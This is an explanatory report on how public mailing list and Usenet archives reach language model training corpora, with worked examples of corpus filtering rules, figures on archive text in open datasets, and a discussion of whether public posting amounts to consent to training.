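# Public mailing list archives as training data for language models: routes, consent and effects on model behaviour

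## Mailing list archives and how language models are trained

A mailing list lets a group hold a discussion by email through one shared address. Its archive is the stored copy of their messages, and many archives are on the open web. Programmers, standards bodies, political radicals, futurists and people living with illness have used mailing lists for decades, some since before the web existed, so the archives hold a long record of argument, advice and confession. AI developers collect this sort of text in bulk. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on trillions of words of text, much of it from public web pages. This raises the question of whether list members agreed to this use, and the harder question of whether their words change how a model behaves. Answering either requires some knowledge of how lists and training work.

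### How a post becomes a web page

GNU Mailman is a widely used list server, a program that runs mailing lists. Its members' manual describes two common types of list: announcement lists, on which one person or group writes to everyone, and discussion lists, on which members write to each other. This report is about discussion lists.

A member sends an email to the list's address. The server may hold it for a moderator to approve, and then sends a copy to every subscriber. *Email Architecture* (Crocker, 2009), a reference description of internet mail, treats the list as a go-between that issues a new message on the author's behalf. The author's name and email address stay in place, but the server can delete attachments, convert the format or add comments. The server also files a copy in the archive.

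Archive software then lets people browse the stored mail. Mailman comes with an archiver named Pipermail, which usually groups posts by month and indexes them by thread, author, date and subject. Hypermail turns a mailbox file into web pages with an index. public-inbox stores messages in git, the system programmers use to track changes to source code, so a reader can copy a list's entire history with one command. MARC and Gmane keep their own copies of lists that other people run. Gmane also makes list mail readable through newsgroup software. According to *Crawling and Preprocessing Mailing Lists At Scale for Dialog Analysis* (Bevendorff, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2020), Gmane has kept every message since its launch in 2002. The paper's corpus of 153 million emails comes from Gmane.

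A modern mailing list can archive messages automatically, without anyone deciding whether to keep each one. Konstantin Ryabitsev of the Linux Foundation has described how this works at kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's development lists. The list server writes each message to a directory, a second program immediately adds it to the public archive, and the archive is then copied automatically to other machines.

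Archives are also copied from one server to another. In 2019, Ryabitsev announced in *This list is now also archived on lore.kernel.org/git* that kernel.org had copied an existing archive of the git developers' list to its own server. Because every subscriber receives every post, an old mailbox can fill gaps in an archive years later. The kernel lists' history reaches back to 1998 partly because people donated their personal collections, according to kernel.org's *List archives on lore.kernel.org*.

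A Mailman administrator can make a list's archive private, so that readers need a subscribed address and a password. Even public lists can require an account. BigBang's *Mailinglists*, a guide to collecting list mail for research, notes that anyone who wants all the public lists of 3GPP, a mobile telephone standards body, must first create one. GNU Mailman's *The Archiving Options Category* explains that a sender can keep a message out of the archive by adding an "X-No-Archive" line to its header. Mailman still delivers the message, and the header doesn't stop subscribers from publishing it.

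### What a message contains

The message below, the list and both people are invented. The message is about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

```
From: Ruth Lindgren <ruth@mail.example>
To: future-talk@lists.example
Subject: Re: Is cryonics worth the money?
Date: Tue, 14 Mar 2000 21:07:33 -0600
Message-ID: <0314.2107@mail.example>
In-Reply-To: <0313.0952@post.example>

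On Mon, 13 Mar 2000, Pete Kowal wrote:
> Freezing wrecks the cells. Nobody comes back from that.

It damages them, yes. Whether somebody can repair the damage
in 200 years is a different question.

> And who pays the storage bill?

Life insurance. Mine costs about as much as cable TV.
My mother thinks I have joined a cult.

-- 
Ruth Lindgren, Duluth
```

The block at the top is the header. Archive software uses the two identifiers in it to work out which post answers which and rebuild the thread. Lines that begin with an angle bracket are text quoted from Kowal, and Lindgren's answers beneath them are inline replies. The last lines are the signature. In the technical standard *The Text/Plain Format and DelSp Parameters* (Gellens, 2004), the number of brackets gives the depth of quotation, and a line of two hyphens and a space separates the signature from the body.

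Lindgren's post is tidier than most. *Netiquette Guidelines* (Hambridge, 1995) told people to quote just enough of the original to give context. Bevendorff and colleagues found that people later largely ignored such advice, and that their emails consist mostly of large blocks of nested quotation, with long signatures and automatic footers. They sorted the lines of list emails into 15 kinds, only one of which is ordinary paragraphs. A program that copies the page above takes Lindgren's name and town, her mother's opinion of her, and two remarks by Kowal that now appear in both his message and hers.

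### Usenet, web forums and chat

Usenet is a distributed system of public discussion groups that is older than the web. Servers pass posts to one another, and anyone with access to a server can read them without joining a membership list. The posts are so similar to email that Schmidt (2015), in *The Usenet Archive*, could use a standard email-reading program to extract details from about 2 million messages, dating from roughly 1981 to 1991. Many servers kept posts only for a limited time, so the early material survives in good part because collectors saved it.

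A web forum keeps its posts in one site's database and often lets authors edit or delete them. Email cannot be changed after it is sent, and Hambridge warned list members that even a system administrator could not retrieve a message. Chat logs record live conversation, usually in short lines with no subject heading and little quotation, since participants can see what came just before. List threads therefore tend to contain longer and more self-contained arguments than chat logs, though many list posts are one line long.

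These differences matter where there is no direct evidence on mailing list text. Findings about Usenet apply to mailing lists fairly well, because the two share their layout and often their authors. Findings about forums apply less well, and those about chat even less.

### Three kinds of list

Engineers use technical mailing lists to do their work in public. On the Linux kernel mailing list, developers submit changes to the operating system's core and criticise each other's submissions. Participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) use lists to argue over standards for the internet and the web. Contributors generally write under their own names and expect strangers to read the archives later.

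A second group of lists served communities with fringe or visionary ideas. The cypherpunks list, which began in 1992, brought together people who wanted ordinary citizens to have strong encryption as a defence against surveillance. Members of the Extropians list discussed life extension and other ways of transcending human limits, and those on SL4 concentrated on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. "Fringe" here means far from mainstream opinion at the time, whether or not the ideas were true. Encryption that governments once treated as a munition now protects everyday messages and bank payments, and legislatures now discuss the dangers of advanced AI.

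Support lists are for people dealing with illness, bereavement or abuse. The Association of Cancer Online Resources ran email lists for patients with particular cancers and for their families. The Usenet group alt.sexual.abuse.recovery served survivors of sexual abuse. People in such groups describe symptoms, medication, violence and despair, mostly to readers they assume are in a similar position, but anyone may be able to read their posts.

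A model trained on the first kind of list might pick up habits of technical argument, and one trained on the second might absorb views about the future of AI. For support lists, the more pressing worry is that the authors could be exposed.

### The stages of training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. It happens in stages, and the stage at which a text is used affects how much it could influence the model.

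Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model reads part of a document and predicts the next token, a unit of text on average a little shorter than an English word. Each error produces a small adjustment to the model. Given Lindgren's message up to the word "Life", it would shift slightly towards predicting "insurance". The *persona selection model*, an account by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists conversation from an internet forum among the documents on which models practise this task. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue an email thread convincingly but may respond to a question with another question as readily as with an answer.

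The next phase is midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) finds no standard definition of the term and uses it for an intermediate phase that mixes general text with more specialised material, such as computer code, mathematics and worked instructions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) adds that the data are of higher quality and that the learning rate falls during the phase, so that later steps change the model less.

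Liu and colleagues also tested the effects of midtraining. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters, gave them different midtraining mixtures, and then trained them all further on the same target tasks. When the target was Python code, a mixture containing 20% code reduced the largest model's prediction error from 2.174 to 1.888. Mixtures of mathematics, instructions, general knowledge or better web pages barely changed it. This suggests that specialised text in midtraining helps mainly with similar text. But the models were very small by current standards, and prediction error is a poor guide to a model's character or opinions.

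Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, often in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and is rewarded according to how well it does.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data as well as the finished models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining used 100 billion, less than 2% of that, and included some instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning to prepare for the later stages. The developers then trained the models on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to handle long documents before starting post-training. For the larger model, everything before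 post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

An archived post copied by a web crawler would ordinarily be used in pretraining, as a tiny part of a very large dataset. Any influence it has must then survive the later stages of training, in which developers shape how the model answers. A large effect from any one list therefore seems unlikely at first, but a list could still have an effect if its text is distinctive and few other people were writing about the subject.

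### Disposition: persona, reasoning style and belief

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many prompts. One odd answer does not establish one, and neither does an answer the user requested, such as an imitation of a cypherpunk. Dispositions come in at least three forms, and a text could affect one without affecting the others.

A persona is the character a model presents or simulates when it answers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters derived from figures in the training data, including real people, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If the theory is right, people who posted to mailing lists are among the sources of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite evidence from models' behaviour and internal workings, but it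 remains a theory, and it does not include an estimate of how much any particular group of writers contributes.

A reasoning style is a habitual way of working through a problem, whatever the conclusion. Lindgren takes Kowal's objections one at a time, grants what is true in the first and narrows the dispute to what remains. A model could learn that habit and use it to argue against cryonics.

As a working definition, a model's belief is a claim that it treats as true across different questions and relies on when it gives advice or draws conclusions. This definition leaves open whether the model has experiences.

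A language model can describe a community's beliefs without being disposed to agree with them. Suppose a model was trained on ten thousand posts from Lindgren's list. A historian asks what the members thought about cryonics, and the model answers that most considered revival possible and paid for storage through life insurance. This answer shows that the model has learned what members wrote, but a model that treats cryonics as hopeless could give the same one. Another user then writes that their father is dying and asks what arrangements the family should make. If the model recommends a cryonics company, and keeps doing so when other people phrase the question differently, it is disposed to agree with the list.

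Knowing that a source is doubtful may not prevent this kind of agreement. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers tried to implant facts in models by training them on synthetic documents, which another model had written for the purpose. Before that training, a Llama model rated the documents in many subject areas as highly likely to be machine-written, but training on them still shifted its beliefs.

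## How archived emails get into training datasets

Mailing list archives can reach a model through a web crawl, a deliberately assembled collection or a paid licence. Web crawls matter most because they supply most of the text in the large open corpora and don't require anyone to ask the people who run a list for a copy. Filtering then removes much of the mail, and a message's chance of being kept varies widely depending on whether it is, for example, a software patch, a long argument or an account of an assault.

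### From archive to corpus

Common Crawl, a non-profit, runs a crawler that follows links around the web and saves the pages it finds. It publishes a new collection most months, free for anyone to use. A Pipermail archive is easy to crawl because every message has its own plain web page and the monthly indexes link to all of them. But each crawl is only a sample of the web, so one crawl may include some of a list's messages and the next crawl others. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* puts the April 2026 crawl at about 2.19 billion pages.

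Developers then turn the saved pages into a corpus. They extract the text from each page's HTML, trying to leave out menus and advertisements. They keep only the languages they want, remove duplicates, and use rules or small classifiers to filter out spam, lists of links and broken text. *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens made this way from 96 crawls. Combining crawls makes the corpus's copy of an archive more complete, because a later crawl may capture messages that an earlier one missed.

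### One email through four corpora

The message below is invented, like the earlier one from Ruth Lindgren. She wraps her lines at 72 characters, as email programs commonly did. The line numbers are not part of the email.

I called the insurance company on Monday. The agent had never heard of cryonics and asked me to spell it twice. She was polite but would not name a storage company as the beneficiary. Her manager said the same thing.

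5  So I have asked a lawyer to set up a small trust. The policy pays the
 6  trust, and the trust pays for storage. It costs more than I had hoped.
 7  My mother is still not speaking to me. Has anybody here done this
 8  without a lawyer? I would like to hear how it went before I sign the
 9  papers next week, so please write soon.

10  Ruth
```

Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 web crawl. Under its published rules, C4 keeps a line only if it has at least five words and ends in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. It drops the whole page if fewer than three sentences remain, or if the page contains a curly bracket or any word on a public list of obscene terms.

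Seven of Lindgren's ten lines end without the right punctuation, so they go. Line 4 ends in a full stop but has only four words. Lines 6 and 9 survive, with 21 of the email's 109 words:

```
trust, and the trust pays for storage. It costs more than I had hoped.
papers next week, so please write soon.
```

A sentence splitter counts three sentences here, just enough for the page to qualify for the corpus. Lindgren's question to the list, which was the point of the message, is missing. The rule about line endings works well for removing menus and buttons, which rarely end in a full stop. In wrapped email, however, a line break coincides with the end of a sentence only at the end of a paragraph or by chance.

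This result assumes that the extraction program keeps line breaks. Pipermail marks messages as preformatted text, so browsers keep them. If the extraction program joined the lines, each paragraph would become one long line ending in a full stop, and everything except the signature would be kept. Many newer email programs also leave wrapping to the reader's screen, which may make later messages more likely to be kept. *c4 urls en.noblocklist*, a list of web addresses from a version of C4 made without the blocked-word rule, includes a March 2018 message from the Pipermail archive at lists.runrev.com.

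The rules that remove whole pages affect some mailing lists more than others. Code written in C uses curly brackets, so quoting one line that contains a bracket is enough to remove an entire discussion of a Linux kernel patch. The blocked words include "rape", so a survivor's message that uses the word is removed, along with any reply that quotes it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that C4's filtering disproportionately excluded text associated with minority identities.

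FineWeb leaves out C4's rule about line endings, which removed about 30% of all tokens in tests. It instead drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67% are under 30 characters. Three of Lindgren's ten lines end in punctuation and two are under 30 characters, so the page passes. FineWeb would keep at least the first nine lines, although a rule on very short lines could remove the signature. An archive's index pages, which consist of subject lines and names, would mostly fail, and a long email with few paragraph breaks might too. FineWeb keeps C4's ban on curly brackets, so it also excludes much of the technical mail that C4 excludes.

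DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), a 2024 project by academic and industry researchers, adds a harder test. The email passes the simple checks, which include a minimum of 50 words. A classifier then scores every remaining page, and only about the top tenth enters the corpus. The developers trained the classifier to recognise text that resembles answers to instructions and well-rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Only running the classifier would give a definite result for this email, but an anecdote that ends in a question doesn't look much like an explanation. A knowledgeable reply to Lindgren about how trusts work would have a better chance. If so, the list messages used to train a model on DCLM are more often explanations than requests for help.

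Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built the fourth corpus, *The Common Pile v0.1*, to contain only text in the public domain or under an open licence. From 52 crawls, they took pages carrying one of three Creative Commons markings, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those that licensed all their content this way. An ordinary list archive has no such marking, so the corpus would exclude all ten of Lindgren's lines.

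On a site with the right licence, the whole email could end up in the dataset. Kandpal and colleagues filtered these pages with a classifier from DCLM, but they set the threshold at 0.0001, low enough to remove only very noisy text. They also filtered by language, length and toxicity, and replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. None of these steps would remove Lindgren's name, her insurance or the quarrel with her mother.

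### Quotations, patches and duplicates

Lindgren's second email is unusual because it contains only the author's own words. For the Webis Gmane corpus, Bevendorff and colleagues labelled all 170,309 lines in a sample of 3,033 emails. Quotations made up 33% of the lines, patches 16%, and paragraphs of the sender's own prose 11%.

Those percentages describe the sample, and the full corpus has a different mix. Bevendorff and colleagues ran their trained labelling program on all 153 million emails, and it classified about 2.5 billion lines as quotation, 2.0 billion as patches, 2.0 billion as paragraphs of original prose and 400 million as automatic signatures and footers. The ratio of quotation to original prose is five to four in the full corpus, compared with three to one in the sample.

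Because replies quote earlier messages, training a model on raw archives would use more repeated text than new prose. Each message usually has its own page, so a remark that six people quote can appear in seven documents. This repetition gives extra weight to whatever list members argued about most. Quoting also makes it harder to tell who wrote what. The angle bracket at the start of a line is often the only sign that someone else wrote it, and if extraction removes the bracket, one member's objections to cryonics run straight into another's defence of it.

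Removing duplicates may not solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams, meaning runs of 20 consecutive words. Lindgren's email has 109 words and therefore 90 such runs. Suppose Kowal quotes the whole message and adds *n* words of his own. His reply has 90 + *n* runs, of which 90 are shared, so the program removes it only if

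90 / (90 + *n*) > 0.9

which means that *n* must be below 10. A reply of "Good luck with the lawyer" would go, but one more substantial sentence would keep the reply, and the full quotation with it. That calculation ignores the angle brackets. If the program counts each bracket as a word, the two messages share no runs at all, because none of Lindgren's lines has as many as 20 words and every run crosses the start of a quoted line.

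Repeated crawling creates another kind of duplicate, because an archived message from 2000 looks the same every time a crawler visits. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because they found that removing them across all crawls did not improve their models. The same email could therefore appear in FineWeb many times.

### Collections made on purpose

The Pile, a training dataset that the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, combined 22 sources. About 0.14% of it was email from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails became public through a US government investigation. They resemble mailing list posts in format, but they were workplace messages whose writers had no reason to expect publication. Researchers have since used them to test whether models can reveal personal data.

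The Pile also contained chat logs from the support channels of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, at about 0.9% of the total. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues collected the same channels' logs from 2004 to March 2025, treated each day in each channel as one document and removed messages from known bots. Filtering left 234,982 documents. The team judged small sources like this to be of high quality and repeated them six times, which brought Ubuntu chat to 7.9 billion tokens, or 0.79% of the training mixture. A general decision to repeat small sources can therefore give a community far more weight than its size on the web would suggest, even if the developer has no particular interest in that community.

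The Common Pile's described sources do not include a mailing list collection, but they do include a newer equivalent, comments from GitHub, a code-sharing site where many software projects now hold their discussions. These comments make up 6.1% of the mixture.

Building such a collection from technical lists would be easy. Aveloxis' *Mailing-List Ingestion (v0.25.7+)*, the documentation for a tool that gathers data on software projects, explains that the Apache Software Foundation's archive can supply a list's mail in bulk, one month per file. A developer who used this service would not need to crawl web pages or extract text from them. The kernel lists are also available in bulk through git. No training dataset built from either archive is publicly known, although a developer could make one privately.

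The Webis Gmane corpus is the largest ready-made collection of list mail, with 153,310,330 emails from 14,699 lists. Bevendorff and colleagues downloaded them over several months through Gmane's newsgroup server. They replaced the name part of each email address with a code and the rest with a dummy domain, and cut the headers down to date, subject, thread, sender and recipient. Only researchers and academic institutions can obtain the corpus, and they may not pass it on for other purposes. These terms restrict access only to the cleaned version. When it was published, anyone could still read the original messages on Gmane's server, so a company could download them itself.

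### A Usenet archive for sale

A seller using the name OwnedByDanes on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face offers the Usenet Corpus 1980–2013 for sale as training data for commercial models. The seller counts 408,236,288 posts from 18,347 newsgroups, containing 103.1 billion tokens. A small sample is free for non-commercial use, but the full set requires a written agreement. The seller names no buyers in the listing.

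More than half of the tokens, 58.8 billion, come from the alt hierarchy, the loosely governed part of Usenet that included alt.sexual.abuse.recovery. The computing groups supply 10.3 billion. The seller presents the posts' age as an advantage because people wrote all of them before language models could generate large amounts of web text.

OwnedByDanes removed newsgroups devoted to pornography or to encoded files such as pictures and software, and then filtered the individual posts. The filter removed only 0.11% of posts, about half of those for containing patterns such as credit card numbers or bulk advertising. C4's rules would have removed far more. The filter did not drop posts for poor punctuation or low educational value, and it left quotations in. A model trained on this set would therefore learn from much the same text that Usenet's users read, including their arguments.

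The dataset's privacy protection is uncertain because its sample rows do not match its description. According to the description, the author field contains a person's display name but no part of their email address, and a code replaces each message's identifier. Yet many sample rows show the author's full name beside an altered address that still ends in the original domain, which can reveal a university or employer. They also show the original message identifiers, which a buyer could use to find the same posts elsewhere.

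### How much archive text there is

If Gmane's emails averaged 253 tokens, as posts in the Usenet corpus do, the Webis corpus would contain about 38.8 billion tokens. This estimate is probably low, because patches are long. Bevendorff and colleagues put 1.5 million of the emails into a 2.8 GiB file, or about 2,000 bytes per email. At that size and four bytes per token, the corpus would contain roughly 77 billion tokens. Unfiltered, the whole of Gmane would equal between 0.7% and 1.3% of the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3.

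Most of that mail is about software. Removing the obvious bug-tracking and patch lists leaves 113 million emails, and removing the three largest computing hierarchies leaves only 24 million. Those 24 million would contain about 6 billion tokens if they were as long, on average, as Usenet posts. Anyone looking for the influence of political or philosophical lists would have even less text to start from.

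Archived email that reaches a training corpus through the web is harder to measure. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* counted C4's tokens by top-level domain and found, for example, almost 34 million from .mil, the US military's domain. Mailing lists have no top-level domain of their own, so this kind of count cannot identify them. Counts for individual sites are more useful. The table gives figures from three sources with very different scopes.

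| Source of the count | Site | Pages | Share of that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, December 2025 | debian.org, whole domain | 384,036 | 0.018% |
| Common Crawl, December 2025 | fedoraproject.org, whole domain | 224,067 | 0.010% |
| Common Crawl, December 2025 | freebsd.org, whole domain | 135,179 | 0.006% |
| Common Crawl, December 2025 | apache.org, whole domain | 99,848 | 0.005% |
| Chou, engineering selection | lists.w3.org | 143,169 | 0.48% |
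| Chou, engineering selection | mail-index.netbsd.org | 92,163 | 0.31% |
| Xu, openly licensed pages | lists.maemo.org | 50,206 | not given |

The figures in the first four rows are upper limits for mailing list pages, because each domain also holds manuals, wikis and software pages. Together, the four domains account for less than 0.04% of the pages that Common Crawl captured that month. kernel.org and w3.org each had fewer than about 93,500 pages in the crawl, although the Linux kernel list alone had 2.4 million messages in the Gmane corpus by 2019.

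Data selection can raise these shares considerably. In *Top scoring URLs using MEDU by MMLU Subset*, Chou looked at the pages that an automatic method scored highest for different subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Among about 30 million pages selected for engineering, the W3C's list archive was the sixth most common site, ahead of English Wikipedia. Its share was more than a hundred times the largest share that all of w3.org could have had in the December 2025 crawl. Differences between crawls may explain part of that gap, but a developer who selects data for technical knowledge is still likely to end up with more technical list mail. No list archive appears among the leading sites for the humanities or social sciences.

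The figure for lists.maemo.org, the archive for Nokia's handheld operating system Maemo, comes from work on the Common Pile's web text. *Add domain counting script*, a code change that wildphoton proposed to the project, adds a program that counts pages and text length for each part of a site. Xu, a Common Pile co-author, published the resulting tables on Hugging Face under the same username. They list 50,206 pages and about 66 million characters for the Maemo archive, or perhaps 17 million tokens. The count covers only the openly licensed part of Common Crawl, and the later check of domains may have removed some of the archive.

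The Maemo figure probably includes many repeats. Of the 22,178 pages from the developers' list, 8,634 come from March 2007. A list of that size is unlikely to have received so many messages in one month. Several crawls probably captured the same pages, and the table includes every copy.

Better counts would not be difficult to produce. In *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*, Hagar and Bandy (2025) published lists of the web addresses in C4 and two other corpora, and domain statistics for 96 crawls before filtering. A researcher could search both for known archive sites and calculate what proportion of their pages each set of filters removes. For a recent crawl, *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* explains how to query the full index in a few minutes for a few cents.

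### Barriers to crawlers

A site owner can publish a robots.txt file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Common Crawl says that its crawler respects these files and tries not to overload servers, and that its page counts therefore understate some popular sites. Other crawlers can ignore the file because it does not prevent downloads. Kandpal and colleagues note that many more sites began to block AI crawlers in mid-2023.

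Some archives have gone further. In 2025 kernel.org placed a program called Anubis in front of its mailing list archive, lore.kernel.org. Anubis makes a visitor's browser solve a small computational puzzle before showing a page. One puzzle takes a reader's browser little work, but solving millions is expensive for a company copying the archive page by page, and simple crawlers cannot solve them at all. There are no public figures for how much list mail this has kept out of training data.

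A new barrier to crawlers mainly protects future messages, and its effect on old ones is probably limited. Anyone can still copy the kernel lists through git, which puts less strain on the server than crawling does, and other sites hold copies of the same lists. Developers also continue to use earlier crawls. For example, the openly licensed pages in the Common Pile come from crawls dating back to 2013.

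### What developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other closed laboratories do not disclose what share of their training data comes from mailing lists or Usenet. They also have not said whether they bought collections like the Usenet corpus or downloaded archives in bulk. The figures above describe open datasets, and a closed laboratory may have used much more or much less of this text.

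Developers who publish a model's weights, the parameters that let others run it, usually don't disclose where its training data came from. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open models and model groups against 24 requirements for disclosing how pretraining worked. Only three met the requirement to report which domains the data came from, and all three were among the 14 entries whose developers also released substantial code and data. The developers of the other 27 released little beyond weights.

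Disclosure of training data has not steadily improved. Meta's first Llama report listed the model's data sources and the proportion of each, but Islam and Zaman found no equivalent breakdown in the reports on Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, disclosure scores fell in 11 and rose in six.

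## Whether posting to a public list is consent to training

Because developers disclose so little, people who posted to a mailing list usually cannot find out whether a model was trained on their messages. Some people think that choosing to post in public was consent to training. Others think a public post gives much narrower permission. They disagree partly because they use "public" to mean several different things.

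### Four meanings of "public"

A post is accessible if a stranger can fetch it. It is meant for the public if its author was addressing strangers or expected them to read it. It is licensed for reuse if the copyright holder has given others permission to copy or adapt it. Its author has consented to training only if they understood that someone might train a model on it, and agreed.

A post can meet one of these conditions and fail the next. A misconfigured server can make a private message accessible. An author can write for the public and still keep the copyright. A draft copyright *FAQ* for the IETF warns that a document does not enter the public domain just because it is on the web. A licence can permit a use that its author did not foresee. The table applies the four conditions to cases that recur below.

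| Case | Accessible? | Meant for the public? | Licensed for reuse? | Consent to training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Linux kernel patch | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the kernel's licence | No |
| A post to a members-only list whose archive later opens | Only after the opening | No | No | No |
| Words that survive only as a quotation in someone else's reply | Yes | Depends on the author | Not by the person who quoted them | No |
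| A 1994 post to a Usenet group about depression | Yes, if a collector saved it | Mainly for other members | No | No |

The kernel patch comes closest to meeting all four. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to accept the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement about their right to submit the code. They also agree that the project may keep a record of the contribution indefinitely, including their personal details, and that others may redistribute it. But the certificate covers only the patch and its record, and a reviewer who replies with criticism of the design does not sign it.

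Since nobody in the table agreed to training, the dispute is really about whether a developer needs agreement and, if so, whose.

### What authors and hosts could express

Since the mid-1990s, Usenet authors have been able to use the X-No-Archive line, which Mailman also recognises, to ask archives to leave out their posts. Living Internet's *Prevent Newsgroup Postings From Being Archived* lists sensitive subjects among the reasons to use it. Murchison, Lindsey and Kohn (2009), in *Netnews Article Format*, later gave Usenet an official Archive header for the same purpose. Both signals cover only storage, so an author cannot use them to accept a searchable archive but refuse training, or to admit researchers but not companies. They also don't affect other people's messages. SuikaWiki's *X-No-Archive:欄* reproduces a warning from a text on the Usenet format that a reply quoting the author can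 still be archived.

Hosts were free to ignore a header asking them not to archive a message, and some did so openly. W3C's *Mailing list policies* make archiving a condition of taking part, even for messages that carry the header. Joe Touch, who manages the lists at postel.org, writes in *Frequently-asked Mailing List questions* that the server holds or rejects any message with the header, so authors must accept archiving in order to post. In *X-No-Archive considered pointless*, the owner of a personal Usenet server with posts back to June 2001 argues that such headers have no meaning in Usenet itself. The owner also rejects others' comparison of ignoring the header to outing a gay person.

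W3C has done more than most hosts to make sure that posters know about the archive. It introduced an approval system in 2002 because some people had been surprised to find their messages to its lists on the web. Jacobs, announcing the system, explained that W3C could not control how other people described its lists. W3C now holds a new poster's message until the poster fills in a form with four choices (Raggett, 2015). The poster can let W3C archive only this message, this message and later ones to the same list, or this message and later ones to any W3C list, or can refuse, in which case W3C neither archives nor distributes the message. W3C calls this informed consent, which is a fair description of consent to archiving. But every choice concerns W3C's own website, so an engineer who picked the broadest option in 2002 had no way to accept or refuse what others would do with the archive.

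When someone first writes to any IETF list from an address, the IETF's mail system holds the message and sends back a notice. By replying, even with an empty message, the sender accepts the IETF's policies and consents to the use of their information under its privacy statement. The 2024 version of that statement states that contributions will become public and limits the consent to the purposes it describes, which do not include AI training.

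Copyright is a separate matter. The IETF Trust, which holds the organisation's copyrights and licences, treats mail to IETF lists as licensed contributions. Under the draft *FAQ*, authors keep their copyright but give the Trust an irrevocable licence. Anyone may publish or translate the unmodified message for any purpose. Modifying it outside the standards process needs permission, which the Trust considers case by case. Reposting a thread is therefore clearly allowed. Training is harder to classify, because a developer copies the message intact but produces something that is neither a copy nor an ordinary adaptation.

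Debian, which makes a version of Linux, tells posters that sending an email to its lists means agreeing to public distribution. Authors keep their copyright, but Debian accepts no obligation to remove a message and rejects the idea that senders can impose their own terms on recipients. Some people try to do this with a confidentiality notice at the foot of each email. When one such email reached the IETF's general list, a participant replied in *Re: very secret* (2023) that these notices are "completely meaningless" in the United States.

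Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a 2024 meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies that discussed the file's limits. The site's administrator controls it, so individual authors may have no say in it. It also doesn't cover copies of the content on other sites, such as the list mail copied by Gmane and MARC. Participants considered putting preferences inside the content instead, but plain text has no place for them. An email has a header that could carry a preference, but archive pages show only part of that header and corpus builders usually discard the rest.

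In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group, AIPREF, to give website owners a standard way to state preferences about AI. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the group put its drafts to a final review that September, and several participants raised fundamental objections. One was that AI is a technique rather than a purpose, so a preference about "AI" does not identify the use that the owner wants to allow or prevent. The group's vocabulary for these preferences was still unfinished a year later. The August 2026 draft, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), carried a warning that its contents did not reflect a consensus, and another draft followed in September. The group is not trying to build a way to enforce preferences, so a crawler could ignore the finished signal, as it can robots.txt.

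A new way to signal preferences also comes too late for most archives. Nottingham and Krishnan report a concern that opt-out systems treat content with no stated preference as available, even if the person who wrote it had never heard of language models. Nearly every mailing list post written before about 2020 fits that description.

### Public posts as free to use

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC in June 2024 that since the 1990s the social contract for material on the open web had allowed anyone to copy and reuse it. He treated sites that had explicitly refused scraping as a grey area. OpenAI (2024) argued in *OpenAI and journalism* that training on publicly available internet material is fair use, a US legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

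Applied to mailing lists, the argument has three premises. The first is that people who post to a public list publish their messages. The second is that readers may learn from anything published and need permission only to reproduce its wording. The third is that training is this kind of learning, because the model picks up patterns from billions of pages and seldom reproduces any one of them. If all three are true, a developer needs no more permission than any other reader.

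Supporters can add that open access benefits the public. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), which draws on interviews with Common Crawl's director and main engineer, describes an organisation founded to give researchers and small businesses the kind of data that only companies like Google had. If every developer had to trace millions of authors and ask their permission, the richest companies would probably cope best. People who preserve old Usenet posts can also be impatient with restrictions. Google bought an archive reaching back to 1995, according to the press release in Grobe's *Google Acquires Deja Usenet Archives* (2001). In *net news*, Bowling (2026) complains that Google has locked the posts away and hopes someone can "liberate" them for historical research, but does not discuss what the people who wrote them would want.

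The weakest premise is that training is ordinary reading. Someone who reads Ruth Lindgren's post about cryonics is probably a list member or curious about the subject. A developer copies the entire archive and builds a commercial product from it, and permission to read a post does not obviously cover that use.

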